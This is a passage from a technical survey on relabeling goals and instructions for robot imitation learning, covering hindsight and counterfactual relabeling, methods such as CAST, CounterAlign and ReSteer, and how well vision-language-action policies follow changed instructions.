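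When goals are images, nearby goals also reveal too much about the next action, because an image from a moment later shows where the arm is about to be. A policy can learn to move its arm to match the image without learning anything about the objects. Mixing in distant goals partly fixes this, but choosing goals by the state of the objects instead of the whole image works better.

If an arm moves but never touches the box, every position the box "reached" is the one where it started, so relabeling counts any movement as a success. This harms imitation learning because the policy learns to copy arbitrary movements whenever its goal is already met. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded starting states that already satisfied the episode's goal. A dataset builder can apply the same rule to relabeled pairs and drop any description of an object that didn't move.

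### Outcomes that depend on luck

Relabeling treats every outcome as if the agent's actions had reliably caused it. Suppose a dataset contains 100 throws of a ball at a high shelf, 10 of which land, and 10 attempts to carry the ball up, 9 of which succeed. Relabeling with "ball on the shelf" keeps the 10 lucky throws and the 9 successful carries. A policy that imitates these 19 examples will throw the ball 53% of the time and succeed in about 48% of trials, although always carrying the ball would succeed in 90%.

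In general, imitation of relabeled data learns

$$p(a\mid s,g)\ \propto\ p(a\mid s)\,p(g\mid s,a)$$

so a common action can beat a reliable one. This is why Ghosh and colleagues need a deterministic environment for their guarantee about fixed datasets.

One way to address this bias is to keep the failures. GCSL discards the fact that 90 throws missed. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) modifies GCSL so that the agent also learns from the goals it missed. Hindsight replay keeps every transition with its original goal, which should reduce the bias but doesn't remove it, because the relabeled copies still come only from outcomes that happened. Drawing new goals without looking at the outcome would avoid the bias, but then most examples would contain no success.

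### Wrong descriptions

Automatically written hindsight labels are often wrong. Eleven people judged the labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for Glossop and colleagues' navigation data and found about 60% of them correct. The model recognised objects and movements well but often misjudged how they were related. For example, it wrote that the robot followed a path when the robot had left the path to approach a building.

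Random errors in the descriptions do surprisingly little harm. Cideron and colleagues started with perfect descriptions of four attributes each, then gave each attribute a 50% chance of being replaced with a wrong one. Only about 6% of descriptions remained entirely correct, but the agent kept about 80% of its performance. It needed fewer than two attributes on average to identify an object, and across many episodes the correct words still appeared with the right objects more often than by chance.

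Systematic errors are more dangerous than random noise because they can make the label predictable from the image again. For example, a vision-language model that sees a cabinet may write "open the cabinet" because that is the usual task, even if the arm only brushed against the door. TREAD seems open to this risk because its first stage lists the sub-tasks before the model has seen the video.

Checking labels against the recorded movement can catch some of these errors. Glossop and colleagues gave the model a list of the robot's actual turns and had it delete the labels that didn't fit. Along with their other processing, this reduced 320,000 labels to 65,000. That is a large loss, but a label that contradicts the movement teaches a policy the wrong meaning of the words.

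### Goals from other trajectories

Hindsight relabeling pairs a state only with goals from the same trajectory. Suppose one recording goes from an office through a hall to a laboratory, and another goes from the entrance through the same hall to a kitchen. Relabeling produces examples of going from the office to the laboratory and from the entrance to the kitchen, but none of going from the office to the kitchen, even though the two recordings together cover that route.

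Goal swapping fills this gap in offline goal-conditioned learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. A program takes the transitions of the first recording and gives them the kitchen as their goal. None of them reaches the kitchen, so imitating them as demonstrations would be a mistake. An agent can still learn from them with the update

$$Q(s,a,g)\leftarrow r(s',g)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',g)$$

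where s′ is the next state, r is the recomputed reward and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The second recording establishes that the kitchen is, say, five steps from the hall. If the office is five steps from the hall, the update gradually carries that knowledge back, and the office ends up ten steps from the kitchen. The idea is older than hindsight replay, since Ghosh and colleagues credit Leslie Kaelbling with showing in 1993 that an agent can relabel a transition with any goal whose reward it can compute.

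The closest test, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, was discouraging. Of the four strategies they compared, the one that drew new goals from everything the agent had encountered in training did worst, while the other three solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly. But the random goals replaced goals from the same episode, and most of them probably gave the agent no reward to learn from. The agents could also collect new data, so they had less need to stitch old recordings together. A mixture of both kinds of goal in a fixed dataset might do much better.

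Swapping risks pairing a state with a goal that can't be reached from it. The estimated value should then fall to its minimum, which is −50 with Andrychowicz and colleagues' discount of 0.98. Another risk is that the update takes the maximum over all actions, including untried ones. If the network overrates an untried action, a fixed dataset provides no way to detect the error, so offline methods usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

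That restriction matters at the junction where all 100 recordings turn left. A program can replace a recording's goal with one on the right, and the agent may learn that turning left is a poor way to reach it. But no recording shows what happens after a right turn, so the agent still has no evidence that turning right would be better.

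## Relabeling with instructions that were not carried out

Counterfactual relabeling pairs a recorded observation with a goal that was feasible there but that nobody pursued. At the junction where every recording turns left, a builder could add the instruction "go to the room on the right", but there is no recording of a right turn to go with it. A policy that imitated the recorded actions under this instruction would learn to turn left when asked for the room on the right.

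The idea appeared earlier in fields where the missing answer is easy to collect. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) addressed models that answer questions about images but often ignore the image. People had mostly asked about things they could see, so "yes" was the right answer to 87% of questions beginning "Do you see a". Goyal and colleagues showed annotators images similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the same question had a different answer. Both images went into the dataset, so the question alone no longer determined the answer.

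Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did something similar for text in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked people to edit film reviews just enough to turn positive ones negative, or the reverse.

In both cases, a person could supply the new answer in one word, whereas a robot's answer is a movement. The two-armed robot that Ji and colleagues simulated needs 14 numbers 25 times a second. A dataset builder who doesn't have a movement that matches the new instruction can generate one, use the mismatched instruction and movement as an example of what not to do, or train the network only to locate the new target.

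### Generating the missing action

CAST, a method by Glossop and colleagues, generates the movement. A dataset with no right turns at one junction usually has right turns elsewhere, and CAST uses them in four steps.

1. A program cuts each recording wherever the robot's heading changes quickly. It labels each piece with a simple "atomic" command, such as "turn left" or "go forward", using only the recorded movement. The cuts become decision points.
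2. At each decision point, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the camera image, the atomic commands and the instructions that describe the recording. It proposes an instruction that the robot could have followed instead, along with the atomic command that would begin it. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the model might propose going to a door on the left, with the command "turn left".
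3. A small atomic policy turns the image and the command into eight steps of movement. It has learned to do this from the labeled pieces in step 1.
4. The program adds the image, the new instruction and the generated movement to the dataset as an alternative ending to the recording.

The atomic policy could also ignore its command, but this is less likely because the labels come directly from the movements, so "turn left" means the same thing in every building. The policy still needs the image to avoid walls.

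For navigation, Glossop and colleagues added 86,000 generated movements to 16,000 recordings.

#### What the lower bound guarantees

CAST's design follows from the lower bound on I(a;g|o) given earlier, which takes a few lines to derive. The atomic command c depends only on the movement a, so once a is known, c reveals nothing more about the instruction g. In symbols, I(c;g|a,o) = 0. The information that a and c together give about g can be split in two ways:

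$$I(a,c;g\mid o)=I(a;g\mid o)+I(c;g\mid a,o)=I(c;g\mid o)+I(a;g\mid c,o)$$

The second term of the first split is zero, and the last term can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(a;g\mid o)\ \ge\ I(c;g\mid o)=H(c\mid o)-H(c\mid g,o)$$

CAST raises H(c|o) by adding different commands at the same observation. It keeps H(c|g,o) low by giving each new instruction a single command.

Variety in the movements matters more than the number of instructions. Suppose a robot went straight on at a decision point, and CAST adds one instruction that begins with a left turn. If the two movements are equally common, the bound rises from 0 to 1 bit. If CAST instead adds three instructions that all begin with a left turn, left turns outnumber straight movements three to one, and the bound is only 0.81 bits.

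The bound doesn't depend on whether the instructions are accurate. If the model writes "turn left to the door" when the door is on the right, the instruction still predicts the generated movement. The bound would be just as high if a random code replaced each instruction. A policy trained on such codes would have to use its goal input but would not learn what "door" refers to.

#### Wrong instructions

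The eleven judges rated about 60% of the hindsight labels and about 70% of the counterfactual labels correct. A correct label had to name objects that were in the scene and accurately describe the movement and its relation to those objects. The generated movement also had to avoid a collision, and likely collisions were a common fault. The trained policy still avoided obstacles well.

Wrong labels can lower a policy's success rate. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) trained policies on LIBERO data with mismatched instructions. Removing the demonstrations flagged by an automatic check raised success from 58.7% to 77.5% on the Goal suite and from 70.3% to 76.7% on Spatial. The gains may have differed because some layouts let a policy succeed without using the instruction. CAST might therefore benefit from stricter filtering, even though it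 works with many imperfect labels.

#### Navigation results

Glossop and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter VLA with and without the counterfactual data. They tested it on a real robot with 27 instructions, five times each, in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park. They report a 27% improvement, but their results for individual instructions add up to a larger difference.

| Kind of instruction | With CAST | Hindsight labels only |
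|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Move along or between structures | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Move relative to an object | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| All | 68 of 135 (50%) | 23 of 135 (17%) |

The best evidence that the policy used its instruction is that it succeeded in 21 of 30 trials of going to objects indoors. Each of the two indoor environments had three named targets. If all three were present each time, a policy that always drove to the same one could succeed in only ten trials.

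The evidence for spatial words is weaker. Eight instructions formed four opposite pairs, such as "Move to the left of the chair" and "Move to the right of the chair". The policy with CAST succeeded in 19 of these 40 trials, while a skilled policy that always took the same side would succeed in 20. The policy without CAST passed a pillar on the requested side in all ten trials, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it largely ignored language.

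When a vision-language model chose atomic commands as the robot drove and the atomic policy carried them out, the robot succeeded in only 26 of 135 trials. Using similar components to create training data worked much better. A simpler network without a pretrained vision-language backbone succeeded in 44 trials after training on CAST's data, almost twice as many as the VLA trained without that data. CAST's data apparently helped more than the pretrained backbone, although the full VLA trained with CAST did best.

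#### Manipulation results

Glossop and colleagues also applied CAST to 60,000 recordings of a robot arm from the Bridge dataset. If the original task was "put the corn in the pot" and a plate was in view, the model could propose "put the corn on the plate". Existing models then supplied the atomic commands and movements, producing 500,000 counterfactual examples.

Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well, with 35 successes in 60 trials for the policy with CAST and 32 for the ordinary one. Glossop and colleagues report that CAST doubled the success rate when distractors were present. Their results for individual tasks add up to 32 successes with CAST and 19 without it, a smaller but still substantial gain.

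Three of the tasks with distractors involved putting a mushroom in a pot, on a cloth or on a plate. The ordinary policy succeeded in eight of ten trials with the plate and none with the pot or the cloth, as if it went to the plate by default. With CAST, the policy succeeded only four times with the plate, but it also succeeded eight times with the pot and twice with the cloth.

#### Missing images

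CAST generates movements but no new camera images, so the dataset shows how to begin a turn towards the door but not what the robot would see after turning. Training uses only movements that start from a recorded image, so the policy has to finish the new task using what it learned from other recordings.

This may make it harder for the robot to recover from disturbances. When someone walked in front of the robot, its success rate on six navigation tasks fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and 43% at night. It often avoided the person but didn't return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the missing images may be responsible, or that the policy, which runs four times a second, may be too slow.

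When an instruction asks for an object that isn't there, the right response is to stop, so no model has to generate the missing trajectory. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes fine-tuning a VLA on 240 episodes covering 27 mismatched instructions, without having operators record failures. Such examples address the problem seen in InstructMove, where π0.5 reached for something even when the named object was absent.

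### Using the mismatch as a negative example

A recording of a robot putting a bowl on a stove can be paired with an instruction the robot did not carry out, such as putting the bowl on a plate. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to train a discriminator, a network that estimates whether an instruction, an image and a movement belong together. The mismatched pairs are its negative examples, and the recordings with their original instructions are its positive ones.

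Choosing the wrong instruction takes some care. Before the robot grasps the bowl, the same movement is right for both the stove and the plate, so treating "put the bowl on the plate" as wrong would mislead the discriminator. An instruction from a completely different scene would be too easy to reject. Kondoh and colleagues therefore score each candidate instruction l′ by how closely its own recordings resemble the current moment:

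$$S(l')=\max_{(o',a')\in D(l')} S_o(o,o')\,S_a(a,a')$$

D(l′) contains the images and movements recorded for instruction l′. S_o measures the similarity of two images, and S_a measures the similarity of two movements. Only instructions with intermediate scores serve as negative examples.

Keeping the instruction and replacing the movement also creates negative examples. Replacing both may produce a correct pair by chance, so these pairs are treated as unlabeled, and the training method allows for a mixture of right and wrong pairs.

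A second discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's movements from the policy's own. The reward combines the two:

$$r=(1-w)\log D_{\text{adv}}+w\log D_{\text{rel}}$$

D_rel is the score for matching the instruction, D_adv is the score for resembling the expert, and w sets the balance between them. Offline reinforcement learning uses these rewards to estimate how much better each recorded movement is than usual for its instruction and image. The policy then imitates the recordings, giving more weight to the better movements.

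The policy never trains on the mismatched pairs, which affect it only through the weights. If each scene has only one instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction can therefore still fit the data perfectly. The method may help by emphasising the moments when the instruction matters. In the examples Kondoh and colleagues show, the estimated advantage of the recorded movement is low at the start, when the task is still ambiguous, and higher while the robot is clearly carrying out the instruction.

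#### Results and costs

Kondoh and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO and tested it on *LIBERO-PRO*. The table shows average success rates across the four suites, in per cent, for the tests that move objects and those that change the task.

| Training | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 26.8 | 24.8 |
| Offline reinforcement learning without relabeling | 37.5 | 31.3 |
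| CounterAlign | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| CounterAlign, with the policy also imitating relabeled pairs | 40.5 | 36.3 |

Most of the improvement with moved objects came from reinforcement learning without relabeling. Relabeling helped more when the task changed, adding about 10 points, as expected from a method that teaches which instructions fit which movements. Also training the policy to imitate relabeled pairs made these results worse, even though Kondoh and colleagues chose pairs that were nearly correct.

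Ordinary π0.5 scored 24.8% on changed tasks, close to the 26% in the rerun that Singh and Kanjilal cite, so Kondoh and colleagues probably gave the policies the correct instructions.

On a real robot, CounterAlign raised success rates on four tasks from 5% to 20%, 48% to 53%, 80% to 93%, and 60% to 85%. These tests changed the starting position of the objects but kept the instructions, so they measure robustness more than instruction following. The gain was small on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with larger and more varied training data. The average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, rose from 3.93 to 4.03.

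CounterAlign needs no new recordings, but its training takes more computing power. The discriminators and other added networks increase the number of parameters in training from 3.4 billion to 12.7 billion. Training requires at least five high-memory GPUs instead of one, although the finished policy is no larger.

### Training the network to locate the target

A person can often mark the right object in an image without knowing how the robot should move to reach it. Ji and colleagues rely on this in an auxiliary loss called linear-decodability supervision. Each training example consists of the first image of an episode, an instruction, and outlines of the target it names and the other candidate objects. If the instruction is new, the example has no recorded movement for the robot to imitate.

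The loss applies to world action models, which divide the image into patches and process each patch through many layers. At three of these layers, a small linear classifier predicts which parts of each patch belong to the named target. The classifier receives only one patch at a time, so it can't search the scene for a target such as a red mug, and the network has to mark the target's patches itself.

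Most of an image is background, and a classifier that always answered "not the target" would be right about most of it. Ji and colleagues therefore average the error within each region before combining the regions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=0.50\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+0.45\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}+0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{background}}$$

They average this over the three layers, multiply it by 0.25 and add it to the usual loss on the original demonstrations. After 1,024 training steps, they discard the classifiers and run the model as before.

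#### Results on familiar scenes

The table shows percentages on LIBERO-CF, which asks for new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes, before and after this training.

| Model | Completed the new task | Reached the named object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1 → 65.1 | 14.4 → 90.3 | 80.9 → 11.4 |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5 → 74.6 | 37.3 → 89.2 | 60.5 → 12.3 |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3 → 29.8 | 32.0 → 59.3 | 48.1 → 28.9 |

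These gains are very large for a method that adds no demonstrations. The drop in completions of the old task shows that the method changed which task the models attempted, not only how well they moved. The loss on the original LIBERO tasks was small. OpenWAM fell from 94.0% to 89.2%, and the other models changed by less than a percentage point.

However, the location labels came from 46 of the 50 test tasks. For each task that changes the object to pick up, Ji and colleagues labeled three of the 50 starting states. The models had therefore seen most of the test instructions and scenes, along with the location of the correct target. Similarly, in RoboTwin-IF, the models received location labels for both instructions in each test scene but demonstrations of only one. OpenWAM's success rate on the instruction without demonstrations rose from 7.6% to 54.4%.

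#### Results on held-out scenes

Ji and colleagues also trained separate models without location labels from seven of the 24 LIBERO-CF scenes and six of the 18 LangGap scenes. The table compares success in these unlabeled scenes to success in labeled scenes when the objects started in slightly different positions.

| Model | LIBERO-CF, labeled scenes | LIBERO-CF, unlabeled scenes | LangGap, labeled scenes | LangGap, unlabeled scenes |
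|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 66.9% | 49.6% | 64.7% | 39.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 79.1% | 67.7% | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 32.0% | 27.4% | 24.8% | 25.0% |

OpenWAM's 49.6% is far above its original 5.1%, so the training evidently taught it something it could use in other scenes. But the unlabeled LIBERO-CF scenes include only 14 tasks, and OpenWAM's 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 68%. OpenWAM also went back to the old task in 32.0% of trials in the unlabeled scenes, compared with 4.8% in labeled scenes.

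#### Real robots and the cost of labels

In a real-robot test, every demonstration showed the robot pressing a red button beside a green one and a blue one. When asked to press green or blue, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA succeeded in none of ten trials, and InternW0-Δ succeeded in four. After training with the auxiliary loss, all three succeeded every time. The models had also almost always failed to place toy vegetables in slots, but with the auxiliary loss, OpenWAM and InternW0-Δ reached 100% success and LingBot-VA reached 60%.

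These movements were probably easy to transfer, since pressing a green button takes much the same movement as pressing a red one a few centimetres away. The method can't teach a robot to open a drawer if the robot has never seen anyone open one.

Labeling takes much less work than recording. Existing image models found the buttons in all 677 button recordings without human help, but 545 of the 1,034 vegetable recordings needed human review, mostly because the objects were harder to separate and identify.

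The extra training can also disrupt movement. On RoboTwin-IF tasks that changed the destination, LingBot-VA grasped the object properly in 95.2% of trials before the training and in 64.4% after it. Its success rate fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.2%, even though it took the object to the right destination a little more often.

Teaching models what instructions mean, without new demonstrations, has also helped with negated instructions. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded on only 2.60% of negated instructions after training on ordinary ones. With added supervision built from the existing data, three VLAs averaged a 69.83% success rate. Training directly on demonstrations of negated instructions did only slightly better.

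### Why a network can represent the goal without acting on it

Training a network to mark an object changes where the arm goes. This is surprising because Jiang and colleagues had found that policies could contain accurate information about the named object and still reach for the old one. Making that information easier to read might therefore have had no effect.

Part of the explanation may be that the two studies looked for the information in different places. Jiang and colleagues trained their classifiers on the network's representation of the instruction's words, which name the object, so it isn't surprising that a classifier could identify it. Ji and colleagues looked in the image patches that show the object. In a model that didn't follow instructions, their classifiers did barely better than chance. So a network can keep the word "mug" but hardly connect it to the mug in the image.

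One example from Jiang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they changed the target from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the part of π0.5 that processed the new name still attended mostly to the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce.

#### Two signals

Ji and colleagues propose that two signals compete on the image patches. A prior signal marks the object the robot usually handled in that scene, and an instruction signal marks the object named in the instruction. The arm goes to the object with the stronger mark.

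To measure the signals, they show the model one image with two instructions, one naming a new target A and the other naming the usual target B. For each instruction, they subtract the network's features for B from its features for A, which gives the differences Δ_A and Δ_B. They then calculate

$$U=\frac{\Delta_A+\Delta_B}{2},\qquad I=\frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{2}$$

U stays the same when the instruction changes, so it contains the habit of going to B. I reverses when the instruction changes, so it is the instruction signal. In one layer of OpenWAM, on scenes without location labels, the average U had a length of 26.1, while the average I had a length of only 3.4.

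The auxiliary loss strengthens I almost by necessity. A linear classifier with weights w must favor A when the instruction names A, and B when it names B:

$$w\cdot(U+I)>0,\qquad w\cdot(U-I)<0$$

Both conditions hold only if w·I is larger than the absolute value of w·U. The network can achieve this most directly by enlarging I. Training mostly amplified a signal that already existed. The average I grew to 14.1 while U shrank slightly to 22.9, and both pointed in nearly the same directions as before.

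#### Changing the signals directly

To test whether the signals control the arm, Ji and colleagues changed them in the original OpenWAM without any training. Adding 32 times the instruction signal to the patches of the named object raised success from 3.8% to 53.0% on LIBERO-CF tasks that change the object to pick up. Moving the prior signal from the old object to the new one raised success to 50.8%.

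This is good evidence that both signals affect behavior. It's weaker evidence that their competition explains ordinary failures, because a 32-fold boost is far outside the network's normal range. U also includes differences in how the two objects look, which the method can't separate from habit. The changes also require outlines of the objects while the robot runs, so they are more a way to study the problem than a practical remedy.

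Jiang and colleagues found signs that training on one task per scene creates the imbalance. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 grouped its representations of instructions by the object they named. Afterwards, its middle layers grouped them mainly by scene. The target was still easy to identify from the representations, but it explained less of their variation. Jiang and colleagues don't establish that this change caused the failures, although one would expect such a change when the scene determines the target in the training data.

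They also estimated from the network's attention that instruction tokens supply only 26 to 28% of the input to π0.5's movements on LIBERO and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. However, attention can be a poor guide to influence. Ji and colleagues found that in Motus, another world action model, attention to the instruction was highest in late layers, but replacing the instruction's contribution there hardly changed the movement, and most of the effect came from the early layers.

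### What the new instructions leave out

Counterfactual examples teach a model about the features that someone chose to change. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2022) found that the edited features in text were useful, but that training on the edits could keep a model from learning other useful features that the editors had left alone. It could also strengthen existing spurious correlations. If editors turn every positive review negative by replacing "good" with "bad", a model can rely on those words and miss negative reviews that use irony instead.

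If every new instruction changes the object but keeps the destination, a policy can learn to pick up the named object and still carry it to the usual place, whatever destination the instruction names.

Ji and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. Their LIBERO-CF labels covered many changes of object but only two tasks with a new destination. OpenWAM succeeded in about 70% of trials when the object changed. On the two destination tasks, it succeeded in 11% of trials from labeled starting states and 1% from unlabeled ones, and it usually completed the old task instead. In LangGap, where this version of the model had labels for eight destination tasks, it succeeded in 36% of destination trials from unlabeled starting states in labeled scenes. The LIBERO-CF destination tasks also have several steps, so missing labels may not be the only reason for the difference.

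A builder can reduce this risk by listing the parts of an instruction that users might change, such as the object, the destination, the spatial relation and the choice of arm, and varying each separately. CAST leaves the choice of what to vary to a vision-language model, which may keep generating the same few kinds of alternative. Counting the alternatives by kind would reveal this repetition before training.

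A stricter test would exclude one kind of change from all the new labels. Ji and colleagues' unlabeled scenes don't provide this test, because each change they measured there was also labeled in another scene. They make no claim about kinds of change that were never labeled, so it isn't known whether a model that has learned to follow new nouns will also follow a new destination.

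## Changing the goal during an episode

Most of the practices described so far keep one goal for a whole episode. Even in a scene with several equally common goals, a policy needs its goal input only until the robot's movement shows which task is under way. If the goal changes partway through some recordings, the policy has to keep using the goal input.

### When the goal stops mattering

Suppose a mug is on the left of a table and a bowl is on the right, and each is the target in half of the recordings. In each 100-step recording, the arm moves forward, turns toward its target, grasps it and lifts it. The table below shows how much information the goal provides as the episode progresses. The state includes the arm's pose as well as the objects.

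| Steps | Arm | Goal entropy given the state | Information about the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Moves forward, the same way for both goals | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 6–10 | Turns toward its target | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 11–20 | Is slightly to one side, which matches the goal in 90% of recordings | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 21–100 | Is close to one object or holding it | 0 bits | 0 bits |

At first the goal is uncertain but doesn't affect the movement. It then affects the movement fully for five steps and partly for ten more. Averaged over the recording, I(a;g|s) is only about 0.1 bits, even though the opening scene leaves one bit of uncertainty about the goal. Better balancing can't raise this average much, because the arm's position already identifies the target in 80 of the 100 steps.

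Changing the goal during an episode can make the instruction informative at a point where it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose 50 recordings pass through a point halfway to the mug, and all of them continue to the mug. The instruction then gives 0 bits of information about the arm's next action at that point. Adding five recordings in which the instruction changes to the bowl there, and the arm turns back, raises this to 0.44 bits. Adding 50 raises it to 1 bit. Each step needs to be labeled with the instruction in force at that step. Otherwise, the first half of such a recording would teach the policy to approach the mug when asked for the bowl.

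### What the arm's position gives away

*ReSteer* tests when images start to reveal the task. It trains a linear classifier on a policy's image features to tell apart two runs that began in the same scene with different instructions. The classifier did poorly before the grasp, but its accuracy approached 100% once the robot had moved an object.

Policies act on this cue. *DeRail* (2026), a study of instructions that change during a task, describes an experiment in which OpenVLA-OFT was partway to a bowl when its instruction changed to "remain still". It lifted the bowl in all 20 trials, and still did so in 17 when the images were masked to show only the robot and the bowl. It never lifted the bowl when it kept receiving the images from the start of the episode. The cue therefore seems to be the gripper's position relative to the bowl, although the frozen images also contradicted the robot's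 joint sensors, which may have disrupted the policy.

Success rates can drop even when the robot hasn't started another task. In another *DeRail* test, the arm began in one of 42 poses close to the paths of some LIBERO-Goal tasks, and the policy received each of the ten instructions in turn. π0.5 succeeded in 74.0% of trials, π0 in 30.2% and OpenVLA-OFT in 25.5%, although all three exceed 95% from the usual starting pose.

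### Switching the instruction partway

The main test in *ReSteer* starts a policy on one LIBERO-Goal task, switches the instruction to each of the other nine at sampled times, and measures how often the policy completes the new task. Each combination of state and instruction is run ten times. Although all three policies tested succeed more than 90% of the time on single tasks, their average success rates after a switch were 0.252 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.295 for MolmoAct (a VLA that reasons about space before acting) and 0.403 for π0.5.

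Policies have more trouble following a new goal when the switch comes later. In *DeRail*'s LIBERO-Goal tests, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 41.1% of trials when the switch came at step 10 and 12.2% when it came at step 25. LingBot-VA fell from 94.4% to 58.9%. The researchers discarded any movements already planned for the old task and cleared LingBot-VA's memory, so leftover plans don't explain the decline.

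Randomising the layout doesn't remove the problem either. On a simulated table with three blocks and a button, π0.5 completed 23.3% of early goal switches and 0.8% of late ones when the objects stayed near fixed positions. When their positions were random in both training and testing, it completed 44.6% and 6.3%. The second policy also trained on twice as many demonstrations per task, so the random layouts may not account for the whole improvement.

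#### Ignoring the instruction or being in the wrong place

A failed switch doesn't prove that a policy ignored its instruction. The demonstrations of the bowl task never start with the gripper beside the mug, so the policy may not know how to reach the bowl from there. In another set of *DeRail* tests, π0.5 completed a wrong task in only 14.6% of its failures. That figure leaves out failures in which it drifted toward a wrong object without completing a task, and there may have been many of those.

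In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both explanations. They measured how much a new instruction changed the planned movement while the robot approached its first target. In all three VLAs they tested, the effect was ten to a hundred times smaller just before contact than at the start. But when they moved OpenVLA-OFT's arm directly to a pose from which the new task's demonstrations grasp the object, its success rate after a switch at step 30 rose from 5.1% to 95.0%. The policy could therefore follow the new instruction from a familiar pose, but usually failed from where the first task had left the arm.

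Both explanations point to the same gap in the data, which is that the new task never starts from states along the old one.

### Finding the states where the instruction has little effect

Testing every switch between ten tasks at 20 different times, with ten runs of each combination, takes 18,000 runs. *ReSteer* therefore uses conditional mutual information to choose where to add data. It estimates this quantity at each state from 32 movements sampled under each instruction. A value near zero means the policy moves much the same way whatever the instruction.

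The estimate correlated with the measured switching score at 0.74 across models and training methods, and at above 0.9 among versions of π0.5.

There is also a theoretical argument for using it. For two equally likely instructions i and j, the information in nats (units of about 1.44 bits) satisfies

$$I(a;g\mid s)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,i),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,j)\big)^2$$

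where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions of movements to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If successful switching in both directions requires a distance of at least ε, it also requires at least ε²/2 nats of information. States below that threshold can't support switching.

The weak point is that a policy can switch tasks successfully without moving differently straight away. Two tasks that begin by grasping the same bowl need the same movement until the grasp, so a good policy would show almost no information about the instruction during that movement and still switch perfectly. Wang and colleagues found that a robot on its way to the bowl could usually still follow other instructions about the bowl, even after it could no longer go to other objects. A low value can therefore mean that the policy ignores the instruction or that the instruction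 doesn't matter yet. Comparing demonstrations of the two tasks from similar states would help distinguish these cases before anyone devotes data to them.

### Generating and refining the switches

*ReSteer* turns these estimates into training data as follows.

1. Run the policy on task A and estimate the information at each state. Choose starting states and new instructions at random, favouring low values.
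2. Label every state in the demonstrations as pre-grasp, transport or place, using the distance from hand to object, the gripper's opening and the object's height.
3. For a chosen state on the way to completing A, find the state in B's demonstrations that has the same label and the shortest connecting path.
4. Move the arm along that path, then let the policy continue under B's instruction. The paper describes this step as motion planning, but the path is a straight-line interpolation. Keep the recording if B succeeds.
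5. Fine-tune the policy on the original demonstrations and the new recordings.
6. Run the new policy with switched instructions, keep its successful runs, and fine-tune it again on these as well.

Step 5 gives the policy examples of both tasks from the same state. Step 6, which the paper calls self-refining behavioural cloning, makes the policy more reliable at switches it can already sometimes perform. The whole procedure can be repeated.

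#### Results in simulation

The full procedure raised π0.5's average switching score on LIBERO-Goal by about 11 percentage points, with gains of 5 to 14 points depending on the first task. Nearly half of the switches still failed. The generated data alone accounted for 8.8 points. Training only on the beginnings of the connecting movements, in the style of CAST, helped less than the full procedure, which suggests that training on the whole movement to the new task helps a policy switch.

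On three LIBERO-Object tasks, the switching score rose from 25.8% to 44.1%, and single-task success rose from 90.3% to 97.2%.

The evidence for choosing low-information states is weaker. In simulation, these states gave steadier gains than random states as the dataset grew. For one switch on a real robot, training on 50 recordings from low-information states gave 80% success, compared with 75% for random states. That difference is too small to show which choice is better.

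*DeRail* reports a separate test using an adapted version of the public ReSteer code. The table shows π0.5's success rates in per cent, from 90 trials per entry. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Training | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | Step 40 | Step 50 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 17.8 |
| Generated switches | 93.3 | 82.2 | 62.2 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 26.7 |
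| Generated switches and self-refinement | – | – | – | – | 31.1 | 32.2 | 30.0 |

The gains are real but modest, and chance could explain several of the differences between individual entries. *DeRail* also proposes a competing method, so its researchers had less reason to tune this one.

#### Results on a real robot

The real-robot test used a kitchen scene with four tasks: closing an oven, putting a tea bag in a drawer, putting a bowl on a shelf, and putting a bowl in a sink. After fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 90% of single tasks and 33% of switches. After fine-tuning with the generated switches, it succeeded in 85% of single tasks and 73% of switches, a 2.2-fold gain in switching. The paper's results for five individual switches average 40% without the generated switches and 93% with them, which don't match the overall switching rates but show a similar ratio.

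#### The quality of the new recordings

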